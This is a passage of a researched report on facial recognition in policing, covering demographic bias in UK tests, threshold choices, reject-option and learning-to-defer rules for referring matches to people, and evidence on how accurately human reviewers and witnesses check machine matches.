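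The verdict at 55 rests on just the seven false alerts from three people mentioned earlier, so it is weaker than it looks. The group averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them, on half of her ten walks. With a list of 18,000 images, that gives an estimated false alert rate of 1 in 1,200 for Black women, only just inside the limit. Another group of 60 Black women might have included two people like her, or none. NPL says there were too few alerts to reveal differences between groups, so the test didn't show that the groups have equal rates. Under NPL's rule, the software would be even more likely to count as fair in a smaller test.

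Real watchlists may also have a different mix of people from NPL's, which had equal numbers from each group, or about 300 Black men on a list of 1,800. If a force's list of the same length had 900 Black men, false alerts for Black men passing the camera would probably triple. For such reasons, the ICO says in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that all forces should routinely test for bias, including bias from the composition of the watchlist.

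The place and the day can affect the results as much as the group does. At threshold 55, the Corsight software found 84% of listed volunteers one day in Oxford Street and 93% one day at Piccadilly Circus. More Black volunteers attended the Piccadilly Circus session, which partly explains why the software appeared to find Black people more easily. A force that compares groups without checking where it filmed them could mistake an effect of the location, such as good lighting, for a demographic difference.

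### A higher threshold for everyone, or several thresholds

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold for everyone, which needs no information about the person in the picture. In the Cognitec test, a threshold of 0.85 kept false positives to 1.2% or less in every group and missed fewer than 5% of people in each. With pictures as good as those in the test, a higher threshold removes most of the gap between groups and misses few additional people. On poor pictures it may miss many more, given how badly Pangelinan's fixed threshold performed. This makes the police forces' complaint about losing leads more plausible.

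Separate thresholds for each group could make false positive rates nearly equal. With the Cognitec software, a threshold of 0.85 for Black women and 0.75 for White men would give false positive rates of 1.2% and 1.6%. But the software would then miss 2.0% of the Black women and 0.7% of the White men. One threshold per group can equalise either kind of error, but usually not both. Compared with using 0.85 for everyone, separate thresholds leave the error rates for Black women unchanged. The software finds more of the White men who are in the gallery, but also returns more wrong candidates in searches for those who aren't.

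Separate thresholds for each group would also require someone to decide which group an unknown person belongs to, perhaps from a blurred still. The 401 volunteers included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, and NPL gives no separate results for them, so it's unclear which threshold they should get. Covering every combination of three ethnic groups, two sexes, four age bands and four levels of image quality would require 96 thresholds. NPL's test had only about 16 people for each combination of ethnicity, sex and age, which is far too few to set a threshold reliably.

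Thresholds based only on image quality avoid sorting people by race. Pangelinan and colleagues consider even this impractical, because a force can't know what kind of picture it will receive. That seems too pessimistic, since the operator has the picture before the search begins. The software could measure the distance between the eyes and choose from a few preset thresholds. In the 18-by-18-pixel test, lowering the threshold from 0.495 to 0.373 raised the share of enrolled men accepted from 33% to about 90%, while wrong acceptances rose from practically none to 11%.

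The objection to lowering the threshold is stronger for the worst pictures, where a lower threshold would accept a third of the people who aren't enrolled. A police force would be making matches easier when the evidence is weakest. Real pictures also have several faults at once, and the distance between the eyes doesn't measure bad lighting or a turned head.

### Refusing bad pictures and buying better software

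A force can instead refuse to search with the worst pictures. In Pangelinan's test, a small drop in resolution separated usable pictures from unusable ones. As the distance between the eyes fell from about six pixels to five, the error rate at the best threshold rose from about 10% to 35%. The cut-off would differ for other software and for real pictures, so a force would have to find its own.

British police don't always filter out such pictures. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's account of the inspectorate's November report, says that auditors found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces. Software could reject many of these automatically, but a bad still may be the only picture of a serious crime, and rejecting it guarantees a miss. Rejecting bad images also does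 nothing about the differences between groups, which appeared even with NPL's good pictures.

Of the remedies here, only better software can reduce both misses and false matches. The accuracy of Bhatta and colleagues' method depended heavily on the underlying network. With shrunken pictures of Black men, it was right 93% of the time using AdaFace but only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, using FaceNet, an older network.

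The Home Office's replacement for the Cognitec software appears to be the Idemia algorithm, which made no errors for any group in testing, as Biometric Update reported. If NPL used the same 60 Black women as in the Cognitec test, this result is encouraging but not conclusive. Even if one Black woman in 20 were prone to false matches, a sample of 60 would include none about 5% of the time. Good results on sharp photographs also don't show how accurate the software is for each group when the picture is poor.

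The Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025) says the Idemia algorithm is intended for a new national facial matching service. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to start operational tests of the replacement early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should come into use that year. But according to Bot Mutiny, the inspectors' November 2026 report still found the police's algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests that police were still using the Cognitec software during the inspection, about two years after their chiefs learned of the bias.

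## When should a person decide instead of a higher threshold?

A person should decide when a wrong match would do serious harm and they can look for evidence the software doesn't have. A higher threshold is usually better when the pictures are good and a mistake is easy to undo. The choice also depends heavily on how well the person checks, since giving a doubtful match to a careless reviewer can do more harm than dropping it.

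### Letting the software decline

With one threshold, a recognition system can only accept or dismiss a match. With two, it can refer any match that scores between them to a person. Engineers call this a *reject option*, where "reject" means declining to decide, not dismissing the match. Chow set out the best way to use it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state Chow's rule, under which a system should decline to answer whenever the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the loss from declining. Suppose referring a match to a person has a loss of 1 and either kind of mistake has a loss of 5. Accepting a match that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as a referral. The software should therefore accept matches that are more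 than 80% likely to be right, dismiss those less than 20% likely and refer the rest.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this doesn't require exact probabilities. An 88% match and a 96% match get the same treatment here, so an error in the probability matters only if it puts a case on the wrong side of a limit. When that happens often, Chow's rule is no longer the best one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) recommends separate limits for the different answers a system can give.

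Many organisations can't say how much worse a mistake is than a referral, so they set a target instead. A border agency might allow one error in 10,000 automatic decisions and automate as many travellers as it can within that limit. Or it might have enough officers to see a fifth of travellers, and want the fewest errors among the rest. Research on such targets is called *selective classification*. The share of cases the software decides is its *coverage*, and the average harm from its mistakes in those cases is its *selective risk*. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener with the basic account of how much coverage a system must give up to become more accurate. Franc and colleagues proved that specifying how bad a referral is compared with a mistake, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage leads to the same kind of strategy, which is to refer the cases where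 the expected harm is above some cut-off.

The score alone can't identify every case that needs referring to a person. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones. A picture of an identical twin is ambiguous because two people fit it equally well. A police artist's sketch is novel to software trained on photographs, so even a high score may mean very little. Raising the threshold doesn't fix this, but a separate filter can reject novel pictures before the recognition software runs.

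### A rule for reviewers who make mistakes

Chow's rule gives every referral the same penalty, but real reviewers do better on some cases than on others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replace the fixed penalty with the errors the person is likely to make on each case. They call this *learning to defer*. In their example, a program that is bad at recognising a rare unpigmented skin cancer should normally pass such cases to a doctor, but not if the doctor is even worse at them. They prove that the older reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

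The same idea gives a rule for a proposed match that has a probability p of being right. A review costs r. The reviewer wrongly accepts a share a of false matches and wrongly rejects a share b of true ones. As before, C_false is the harm done by acting on a false match and C_miss the harm done by losing a true one. The expected costs are:

accept automatically: (1 − p) × C_false

refer: r + p × b × C_miss + (1 − p) × a × C_false

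dismiss: p × C_miss

Referral therefore beats automatic acceptance when

r + p × b × C_miss < (1 − p) × (1 − a) × C_false

The left side is the reviewer's time plus the harm from true matches the reviewer rejects. The right side is the harm the reviewer prevents by catching false matches.

Suppose r = 1, C_miss = 10, C_false = 1,000, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The left side is then 1 + p and the right side is 700 × (1 − p), and they are equal when p is 699/701, or about 99.7%. The software shouldn't accept any match below that without a review. If a false match does 100 times as much harm, so that C_false is 100,000, the limit rises to about 99.997%.

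A reviewer who approves nearly everything adds little. With a = 0.95 and C_false back at 1,000, the limit falls to about 96%. (These numbers are a bit unfair, since this reviewer accepts 95% of false matches and only 90% of true ones. Someone who approves 95% of everything at random gives a limit of about 97%.)

So far the choice has been between referring a match and accepting it, but the software could also drop it. Madras and colleagues use two thresholds for this reason, and the lower one matters more than one might expect. This table shows the range of p in which referral costs less than both alternatives, with C_false at 1,000:

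| Reviewer | If a miss costs 10 | If a miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 10% to 99.9% | 0.2% to 99.9% |
| Accepts 30% of false matches, rejects 10% of true ones | 97.4% to 99.7% | 40% to 93% |
| Accepts 95% of false matches, rejects 10% of true ones | Never | Never |

The range in the middle row is narrow because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose there are 100 matches, each 90% likely to be right, and a miss costs 10 while a false match costs 1,000. Dismissing them all would lose 90 true matches, at a cost of 900. A reviewer would stop seven of the ten false matches, but the other three would cost 3,000. Review is therefore much better than accepting all 100, which would cost 10,000, but worse than dismissing them all.

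When a miss is nearly as serious as a false match, the range is far wider, because dropping a correct match then does serious harm. But with a miss set at 500, the rule also lets the software act alone on a 95% match. Most people would reject that for an arrest, so they must think either that a wrongful arrest is more than twice as bad as a missed offender or that the two harms shouldn't be traded against each other.

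The rule also assumes one proposed match at a time, but a police search returns a ranked list. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that most theory in this field concerns single answers. If the top two candidates on a list are equally likely to be the person in the probe, neither can have more than a 50% chance, which is far below 99%.

### Tired reviewers, long queues and unequal referrals

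Reviewers' error rates change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If face reviewers declined as much, a would rise from about 0.17 to 0.28. In the first example, the upper limit for referral would hardly change, but the lower one would rise from 95.6% to 97.3%, so by late morning it would be better to drop matches between those two values than to review them.

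Mou and colleagues built a system that estimates an expert's current reliability from recent results and sends the expert fewer cases when reliability falls. In tests with simulated experts on pictures, chest X-rays and hateful posts, it made better use of the experts than a system that ignored changes over time. But the system needs feedback on whether the expert was right. Hospitals often find this out, but the police may never discover who was in a blurred picture, especially after a reviewer has rejected the right person.

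The cost of a review, r, also changes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats experts as a limited resource, so r rises when they are busy. Grother and colleagues describe a driving licence office that receives tens of thousands of photographs a day and sets its threshold so that the number of candidates fits the staff available to check them. This is sensible administration, but it means that the number of reviewers, rather than the harm a mistake would do, determines which matches nobody checks.

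Referral can also be unfair. People in small groups are more likely to get an uncertain result, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that systems that give no decision when confidence is low treat small subgroups differently. At a border gate, the people the software refers wait longer than others. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to delay people it would rather not serve. An agency can check for both problems by measuring how often it refers members of each group and how long they wait.

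### What a test can certify

A threshold of 99.7% or 99.997% is useful only if someone can show that the software's matches are that reliable. Even a test with no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is q, the chance of seeing no errors in N independent trials is (1 − q)^N. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/N, so after N trials without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/N. This is called the *rule of three*. Iyer (2015) lists a 1983 medical paper about it, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

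For the 3,914 searches in which NPL found no false positives at a threshold of 0.90, 3/N is about 0.08%, the one in 1,300 mentioned earlier. But the rule assumes independent searches, and these reused the same 401 people. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a guide by Mansfield and Wayman, warns that ten pairs of samples from each of a hundred people give less certainty than one pair from each of a thousand. At a threshold of 0.80, NPL's false positive rate was 2.7% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, about twice the 0.26 points expected from independent searches. Doubling the standard error is equivalent to having a quarter of the data, so the 3,914 searches gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The rate at 0.90 could therefore be as high as 0.3%, or 0.75% if each volunteer counted only once.

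These are rates for searches, but the referral rule needs the probability that a match is right. If half of all searches are for people in the gallery, a true positive rate of 91.9% and a false positive rate of 0.3% mean that 99.67% of matches are right, just short of the 99.71% limit in the first example. If one search in ten is for someone in the gallery, 97% are right. The test can't come close to certifying 99.997%, which would take about 100,000 independent matches at that level of confidence, all of them correct. Estimating such a small error rate, rather than setting an upper limit on it, takes even more. Under Mansfield and Wayman's *rule of 30*, a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. At an error rate of 0.003%, that means a million trials.

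Laboratory figures may also not hold in use. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield recall in *Fundamental Issues in Biometric Performance Testing* that the US Biometric Consortium, the government's focal point for biometrics, was asking in 1994 why field results often differed from laboratory results by orders of magnitude. The FBI was cautious with its national fingerprint system. According to the National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010), it tracked the system's performance on real cases for five years after launch before settling the threshold for automatic hits.

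The rule of three also applies to reviewers. A supervisor who plants 30 false matches in a reviewer's work and sees all of them caught still can't rule out that the reviewer accepts 10% of false matches. Whether human review makes a low threshold safe depends on a and b, but NPL left the operators' checks out of its evaluation, so its report gives no values of either for British police.

### What a person can add

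Face-comparison software uses only the faces. A person can also find out that the matched man was in hospital that night, or is four inches too short. If such a fact is 100 times less likely when the match is right than when it is wrong, Bayes' rule lowers a 99% probability that the match is right to about 50%. Mou and colleagues argue formally that an expert who has information the software lacks can outperform even the best possible software.

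Porcha Woodruff's arrest shows both the value of such evidence and how easily people ignore it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts that Woodruff spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking when eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. No threshold could have ruled Woodruff out on that ground, because face recognition compares only faces. Officers arrested Woodruff even though any officer who watched the footage could have ruled her out.

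Software could use some outside evidence. For example, a program could automatically check whether each candidate was in prison on the day of the crime. The argument is therefore for using more evidence, and a person is needed only for evidence that nobody anticipated. Such evidence is usually plentiful in a criminal case but scarce at an office door.

Some harms are permanent, like the 11 hours Woodruff lost. That is a reason for a person to decide only if they can get better evidence, or can take a milder step first, such as asking for another document. A reviewer's mistakes are permanent too, and the referral rule accounts for them. When C_false rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the range in which referral is best moves from 97.4%–99.7% to 99.973%–99.997%. The best choice for a 99% match is then to do nothing, because a reviewer who passes 30% of false matches isn't nearly reliable enough to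 guard against harm that severe. Permanent harm is therefore a reason to wait for better evidence before doing anything drastic.

A third argument is that people arrested by the police or thrown out of a shop are owed reasons and a person who will answer for the decision. This would be true even if the software made fewer mistakes than any officer. A score is a poor reason because the person can't dispute it. Companies keep their templates secret, so even the police can't say which features produced a match. An officer, by contrast, can say that the suspect's car was parked outside and that a witness picked out the suspect, and a lawyer can challenge both claims.

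The weakness of this argument is that a person can be answerable without examining each case. A chief constable could take responsibility for a threshold, publish it and compensate people for the mistakes. An officer who approves 95% of matches is named as the decision-maker but gives no reasons. Reasons have to be given while they are still useful. An employee who is refused entry to the office can ring the front desk and sort it out afterwards, but somebody needs to have the reasons for an arrest beforehand, and in many places the law has its own requirements.

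*When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated job interviews, similarly argues that a system's confidence alone can't determine whether it should decide. A candidate's partial answer may not support either a favourable or an unfavourable judgement, however confident the system is. The paper proposes explicit requirements that a case must meet before the system may act on it, but doesn't show that this leads to better decisions. A police force could adopt a similar requirement by forbidding any arrest without evidence independent of the picture, whatever the score.

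### The case for leaving it to the software

The best algorithms are better than most people at comparing faces. In a 2018 study, NIST and several universities gave people 20 pairs of faces, chosen to be extremely difficult, and asked how likely each pair was to show the same person. They also ran four algorithms on the same pairs. Biometric Update's *Researchers find combination of human experts and algorithms most accurate* reports that the best algorithms did as well as highly trained professionals, although three years earlier the best had only equalled untrained students. Software has since improved a good deal. Ahmed Abbasi, who led a recent comparison at the University of Notre Dame, says in the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* that "top-tier AI is now as good as the best human experts". He adds that, by that standard, a large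 part of the population isn't very good at recognizing faces.

Software also gives the same two pictures the same score every time, so a tester can measure its errors once and expect them to stay the same on similar pictures. But this consistency also means that if the software confuses a woman with someone on the watchlist, it may do so every time she walks to work, while different officers might not all make the same mistake.

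People are too slow to check every case. In 2018, the more accurate programs took between 4 and 500 milliseconds to search a database of a million people, while a person needs most of a minute for one careful comparison. Sending every traveller at an airport to an officer would make everyone wait and tire the officers, who would then make more mistakes with the few travellers who need attention.

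Together, these points make a good case for automation wherever the decision is only about resemblance and the stakes are modest. They also weaken the common argument that a person should review the pictures the software can't match reliably. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "human adjudication becomes necessary" when a photograph is so old or poor that true and false matches have similar scores. But review helps only if the person can get information from the picture that the software can't. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) found that people did no better than guessing when the eyes in a picture were ten pixels apart or fewer. Software may have the better method for such pictures, since Pangelinan and colleagues found that using agreement among ten matchers kept false matches low. If the matchers don't agree, the right conclusion is that the person in the picture is unknown.

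People and software do make different mistakes, however. In the 2018 study, combining an examiner's judgement with an algorithm's gave better results than either alone, or than several examiners together. The examiners and algorithms judged the pairs separately, so this is evidence for having people judge independently of the software. A police reviewer usually sees only what the software has picked out, and Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) found in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* that knowing the software's verdict biases the reviewer's own. A force that wants a second opinion should collect it before showing anyone the score.

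### Does human review justify a lower threshold?

It justifies lowering the threshold a little, but not as far as police sometimes go. NPL's results for the Cognitec software show why. Suppose, as before, that half of 1,000 searches are for people in the gallery, and that a reviewer accepts 30% of false matches and 90% of true ones. The table shows what each step down adds, before and after the review:

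| Threshold lowered | True matches added | False positives added | True matches left after review | False positives left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.90 to 0.85 | 27.5 | 1 | 24.8 | 0.3 |
| From 0.85 to 0.80 | 8 | 12.5 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| From 0.80 to 0.75 | 2.5 | 52 | 2.3 | 15.6 |
| From 0.75 to 0.70 | 1.5 | 97.5 | 1.4 | 29.3 |

The second step, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80, seems reasonable with review because it adds more right results than wrong ones. Without review, it adds more wrong ones. The last step is bad either way, because the reviewer approves about 20 wrong people for every right one. Poorer pictures would change all these numbers.

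Reviewers probably wrongly accept fewer than 30% of the false matches that a low threshold lets in, because the pairs look less alike. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs that commercial software had wrongly matched. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that only a low threshold lets in, and 21% of those that also pass a high one. Even if reviewers accepted only 8.5%, the last step in the table would leave about eight wrong people for 1.4 right ones.

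The same experiment lets us compare a reviewer with a higher threshold. With good photographs, tightening the threshold from one false match in 1,000 comparisons to one in 100,000 removes 99% of false matches, and the software still misses no more than 1% of genuine pairs. Keeping the lax threshold and adding an untrained reviewer removes roughly 90% of false matches. The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine pairs, though Edakoth and colleagues had picked the lowest-scoring ones. So for good photographs, the higher threshold is the better first step. A reviewer added afterwards would still catch about four-fifths of the remaining false matches.

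When pictures are poor, a strict threshold rejects most of the true matches, as happened with the blurred mugshots. A police force may reasonably prefer a lower threshold and a careful reviewer if the crime is serious and the picture is still clear enough for a person to judge.

### Comparing the faces and deciding what to do

People use "human review" to mean both comparing two faces to judge whether they look like the same person and deciding what to do about the result. The second decision is the one that matters to someone facing arrest. A person who is excellent at comparing faces may know nothing about the case, and the detective who knows the case may be very bad at comparing faces.

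A reviewer's approval is useful but limited evidence of resemblance. If the reviewer accepts 90% of true matches and 30% of false ones, approval multiplies the odds that a match is right by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. That raises a 50% chance of being right to 75%, and a 90% chance to about 96%. The untrained volunteers' results with a strict threshold give almost the same factor, 0.67 ÷ 0.21, or about 3.2. Agreement between the computer and the examiner doesn't settle an identification, because both were looking at the same face. If the suspect has an identical twin, they could both be wrong for the same reason, and a third examiner would probably agree with them. Grother and colleagues suggest that operators label the twins in their databases and set up procedures for handling false matches between them.

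Checking other evidence, by contrast, can catch lookalikes. Suppose a detective investigates each match the reviewer approves, stops nine-tenths of the remaining false ones and wrongly drops a tenth of the true ones. Together, the reviewer and the detective accept 3% of false matches and reject 19% of true ones. Even if the whole process costs five times as much as a quick look, referral is worthwhile over a much wider range. For a crime in which a miss costs 500, it is the best choice for any match between 8% and 91%, compared with 40% to 93% for the reviewer alone. A weak match can therefore be a useful lead, provided that somebody actually investigates it and nothing happens to the suspect in the meantime.

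A person can require more evidence for steps that would do more harm. A 10% match may justify looking up where someone lives, but not knocking on their door and accusing them, let alone handcuffing them. An officer on the street who gets an alert from a live camera has less time, but can still compare the faces, ask the person's name and look at a bank card before deciding whether to detain them.

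## How well do people check a machine's matches?

Most people check a machine's matches badly, though a few do it very well. In a test with real passport photographs, staff who reviewed face search results for their job got about half the lists of possible matches wrong, as did untrained people. Specialist examiners got about three in ten wrong. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call *automation bias*.

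### Passport staff, students and examiners

The Australian Passport Office searches its database with each new application to catch people who already hold a passport under another name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) based an experiment on this task. They searched more than a million passport pictures with Cognitec's software and kept the eight highest-ranked faces for each applicant. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that nobody matched.

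The 24 passport officers who did such checks in their daily work were right on 48.1% of the lists, and 48 untrained people were right on 47.6%. Seven specialist examiners, who investigate suspected fraud, were right on 69.1%.

Someone who answered "nobody" every time would have scored 50% but never caught a fraud. The officers found some of the applicants, but they lost as much accuracy by picking strangers. The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they wrongly answered "nobody" about as often as everyone else. Avoiding wrong picks is the more useful skill in police work, where a wrong pick can lead to an arrest.

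The officers' length of service at the passport office, which ranged from two months to 26 years, didn't predict their accuracy. Individual scores among the staff ranged from 20% to 85%. Comparing a photograph with a live person is difficult too. In White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, officers accepted 14% of the people who presented a card with someone else's photograph.

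The 2015 software is now obsolete, but later tests have confirmed that some people are much better than others at checking matches. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reports that seven *super-recognisers*, people with a rare natural talent for recognising faces, scored 76% on the same kind of list, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance.

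The 2018 study by NIST and several universities also included comparison groups of 31 students and 53 fingerprint examiners, who are trained to compare images but not faces (UNSW, 2018). Everyone rated each pair of pictures on a seven-point scale, from certain that they showed the same person to certain that they didn't. Face examiners did better than the general population, but NIST's slides on the results report no statistical difference between face examiners, less specialised reviewers and super-recognisers. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that individual scores ranged from chance to perfect, so a job title is a poor guide to how well a particular person will do.

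The examiners' advantage also holds for partly covered faces. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025) tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on 20 pairs of faces, with one face in each pair partly covered by a mask. Both groups did better than untrained people.

### Longer lists and better software

Reviewers check matches less accurately when the system gives them more candidates. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners chose the wrong person more often and the right person less often. Police lists can be even longer. Argueta and colleagues note that the list in Robert Williams's case had 243 candidates, and that the examiner chose the ninth.

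A longer list is also more likely to include the right person, so the best length depends on how often the software ranks that person low. Good modern software rarely does this with a clear picture, so there is little reason to show a reviewer 100 faces.

Better software can make people worse at checking its matches. Argueta and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Clothier and colleagues compared how people did with candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. With the newer algorithms, people found the right person less often when that person was on the list, and picked a stranger more often when that person wasn't. The newer algorithms were better at finding lookalikes, so the wrong candidates were harder to rule out.

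Newer software can still help the police find more people, even if reviewers do worse with its lists. Suppose an old program lists the right person in 80% of searches for people who are enrolled, and a reviewer then spots that person 70% of the time. Together they find 56%. If a new program lists the right person 98% of the time but the reviewer spots them only 60% of the time, they find about 59%. The harm comes in searches for people who aren't enrolled, where everyone listed is a stranger and the new program finds more convincing ones. A threshold would leave many of those lists empty, so it becomes more useful as the software improves.

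### What a verdict on the screen does

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) was among the first studies to test how an on-screen verdict affects people who compare faces. Participants saw pairs of faces with labels from a fictitious algorithm, which was right 60% of the time, wrong 20% and undecided for the rest. They did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to ignore it.

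Howard and colleagues repeated the test with 376 volunteers in Maryland and 12 difficult pairs. Some volunteers saw no labels, while the others saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people". The researchers swapped the labels between two versions of the survey, so the labels were unrelated to whether a pair actually matched.

| What volunteers were told | Pairs of different people they accepted | Pairs of the same person they accepted |
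|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels hardly changed the volunteers' overall accuracy, which stayed between 73% and 75%. Howard and colleagues concluded that people could still tell the faces apart about as well as before, but that the label changed how much resemblance they required. A reviewer therefore has a threshold too, and being told "same person" lowers it. With that label, the volunteers' approval was weaker evidence of a correct match. It multiplied the odds by about 2.9, compared with about 3.7 (0.70 ÷ 0.19) without a label, although the sample is too small to be sure of the difference.

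It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or another person, even though more volunteers said they distrusted people (18%) than computers (8%). Warning people not to trust the machine may therefore do little good.

The bias seems to grow as the comparison gets harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found, in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, that the algorithm's verdict swayed people more when the people pictured wore masks. Blurred stills may well have the same effect. A police reviewer who receives only candidates above a threshold is in effect being told that each one is possibly the same person.

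More recent experiments use software with realistic accuracy. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated system's answer and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

The system's advice raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have scored 92.3% by always copying its answer. They switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer a third of the time if they had been guessing, compared with 7% if they had been certain.

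Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, had already found the same pattern. Participants often accepted the system's mistakes, even when it went wrong only on pairs that people normally find easy, and they also overruled many of its correct answers. Someone who can't tell which of the system's answers are wrong will trust it too much in some cases and too little in others.

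These results are weaker evidence against human review than they seem, because they count false matches and misses equally, although a false match can do far more harm. The participants were also members of the public, and they could no longer see the pictures when they gave their final answer, whereas a police reviewer can look again.

### When the second check repeats the first mistake

People often miss the errors that recognition software makes, mainly because the software passes on only the faces it rated most similar. Almost anyone could reject most of the strangers in a gallery, but the reviewer never sees them and gets only the hardest cases.

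White and colleagues saw this effect in their results. In an older experiment, people had picked the non-matching faces for the line-ups from a small collection, and participants made errors about 30% of the time. When software had picked those faces from over a million, participants made errors more than 50% of the time. Some of the extra errors came from the age of the photographs, but ageing can't explain why the error rate was just as high when the applicant wasn't on the list, since there was no older picture to recognise.

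People and software also partly agree about which faces look alike. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) compared human similarity ratings with an algorithm's scores. The correlation was 0.54 for pairs of the same person, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.43 for pairs of different people, but there were only 16 of these, too few to rule out chance. It is therefore still uncertain how much people and software agree on pairs of different people, which are the pairs that can produce false matches.

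Shared causes of error greatly weaken a second check. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same false match in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. Now suppose that a quarter of false matches involve a close lookalike, whom each reviewer accepts 90% of the time, and that each accepts only 10% of the rest. Each reviewer still accepts 30% overall (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), but the chance that all of them accept is much higher:

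| Reviewers who must all agree | False matches accepted if errors are independent | False matches accepted if lookalikes fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 9% | 21% |
| Three | 2.7% | 18% |

In the last column, a third reviewer makes almost no difference, because nearly all the false matches that two reviewers accept are lookalikes. The table also applies only to reviewers who work separately. If the second sees the first's decision, Howard and colleagues' results suggest that they will agree even more often.

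A second opinion helps most when it comes from a person or system that makes different mistakes. In the 2018 study, NIST found that one examiner and the best algorithm together did better than two examiners. The researchers combined the separate ratings by averaging them. If an examiner rates a pair +1 (leaning towards the same person) and the algorithm's score converts to −3 (certainly different people), the average is −1, and the pair counts as a probable non-match. The algorithm was no better than the best examiners, so much of the gain probably came from errors that cancelled out.

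Averaging a person's judgment with the algorithm's doesn't always improve accuracy. NIST's slides show a region where the algorithm alone is more accurate than the combination, presumably where the person is a poor judge of faces.

### An innocent lookalike in a photo line-up

Police sometimes ask a witness to check a match by placing the matched person's photograph in a line-up. If the witness picks that photograph, it isn't independent evidence, even though the witness saw the crime, because the software has already chosen someone who resembles the culprit and the witness is also judging resemblance.

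Argueta and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with 104 students and 622 line-ups. The students did not watch a crime, either live or on video. Each student held a photograph of a man and sorted eight more pictures into two piles, one for that man and one for other people. Four of the eight showed him, and the student had to sort all eight correctly before going on. After a one-minute break, the student looked at six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the man.

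Five of the six photographs showed *fillers*, people included only to fill out the line-up. The sixth showed either the right man or the closest lookalike that face recognition software had found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. Each man's fillers stayed the same whichever sixth photograph was used.

| Sixth photograph | Line-ups | Students chose it | Students chose a filler | Students chose nobody |
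|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

People were more than twice as likely to choose a lookalike from the largest gallery as one from either smaller gallery, a statistically significant difference. Increasing the gallery from 500 to 5,000 images had no measurable effect.

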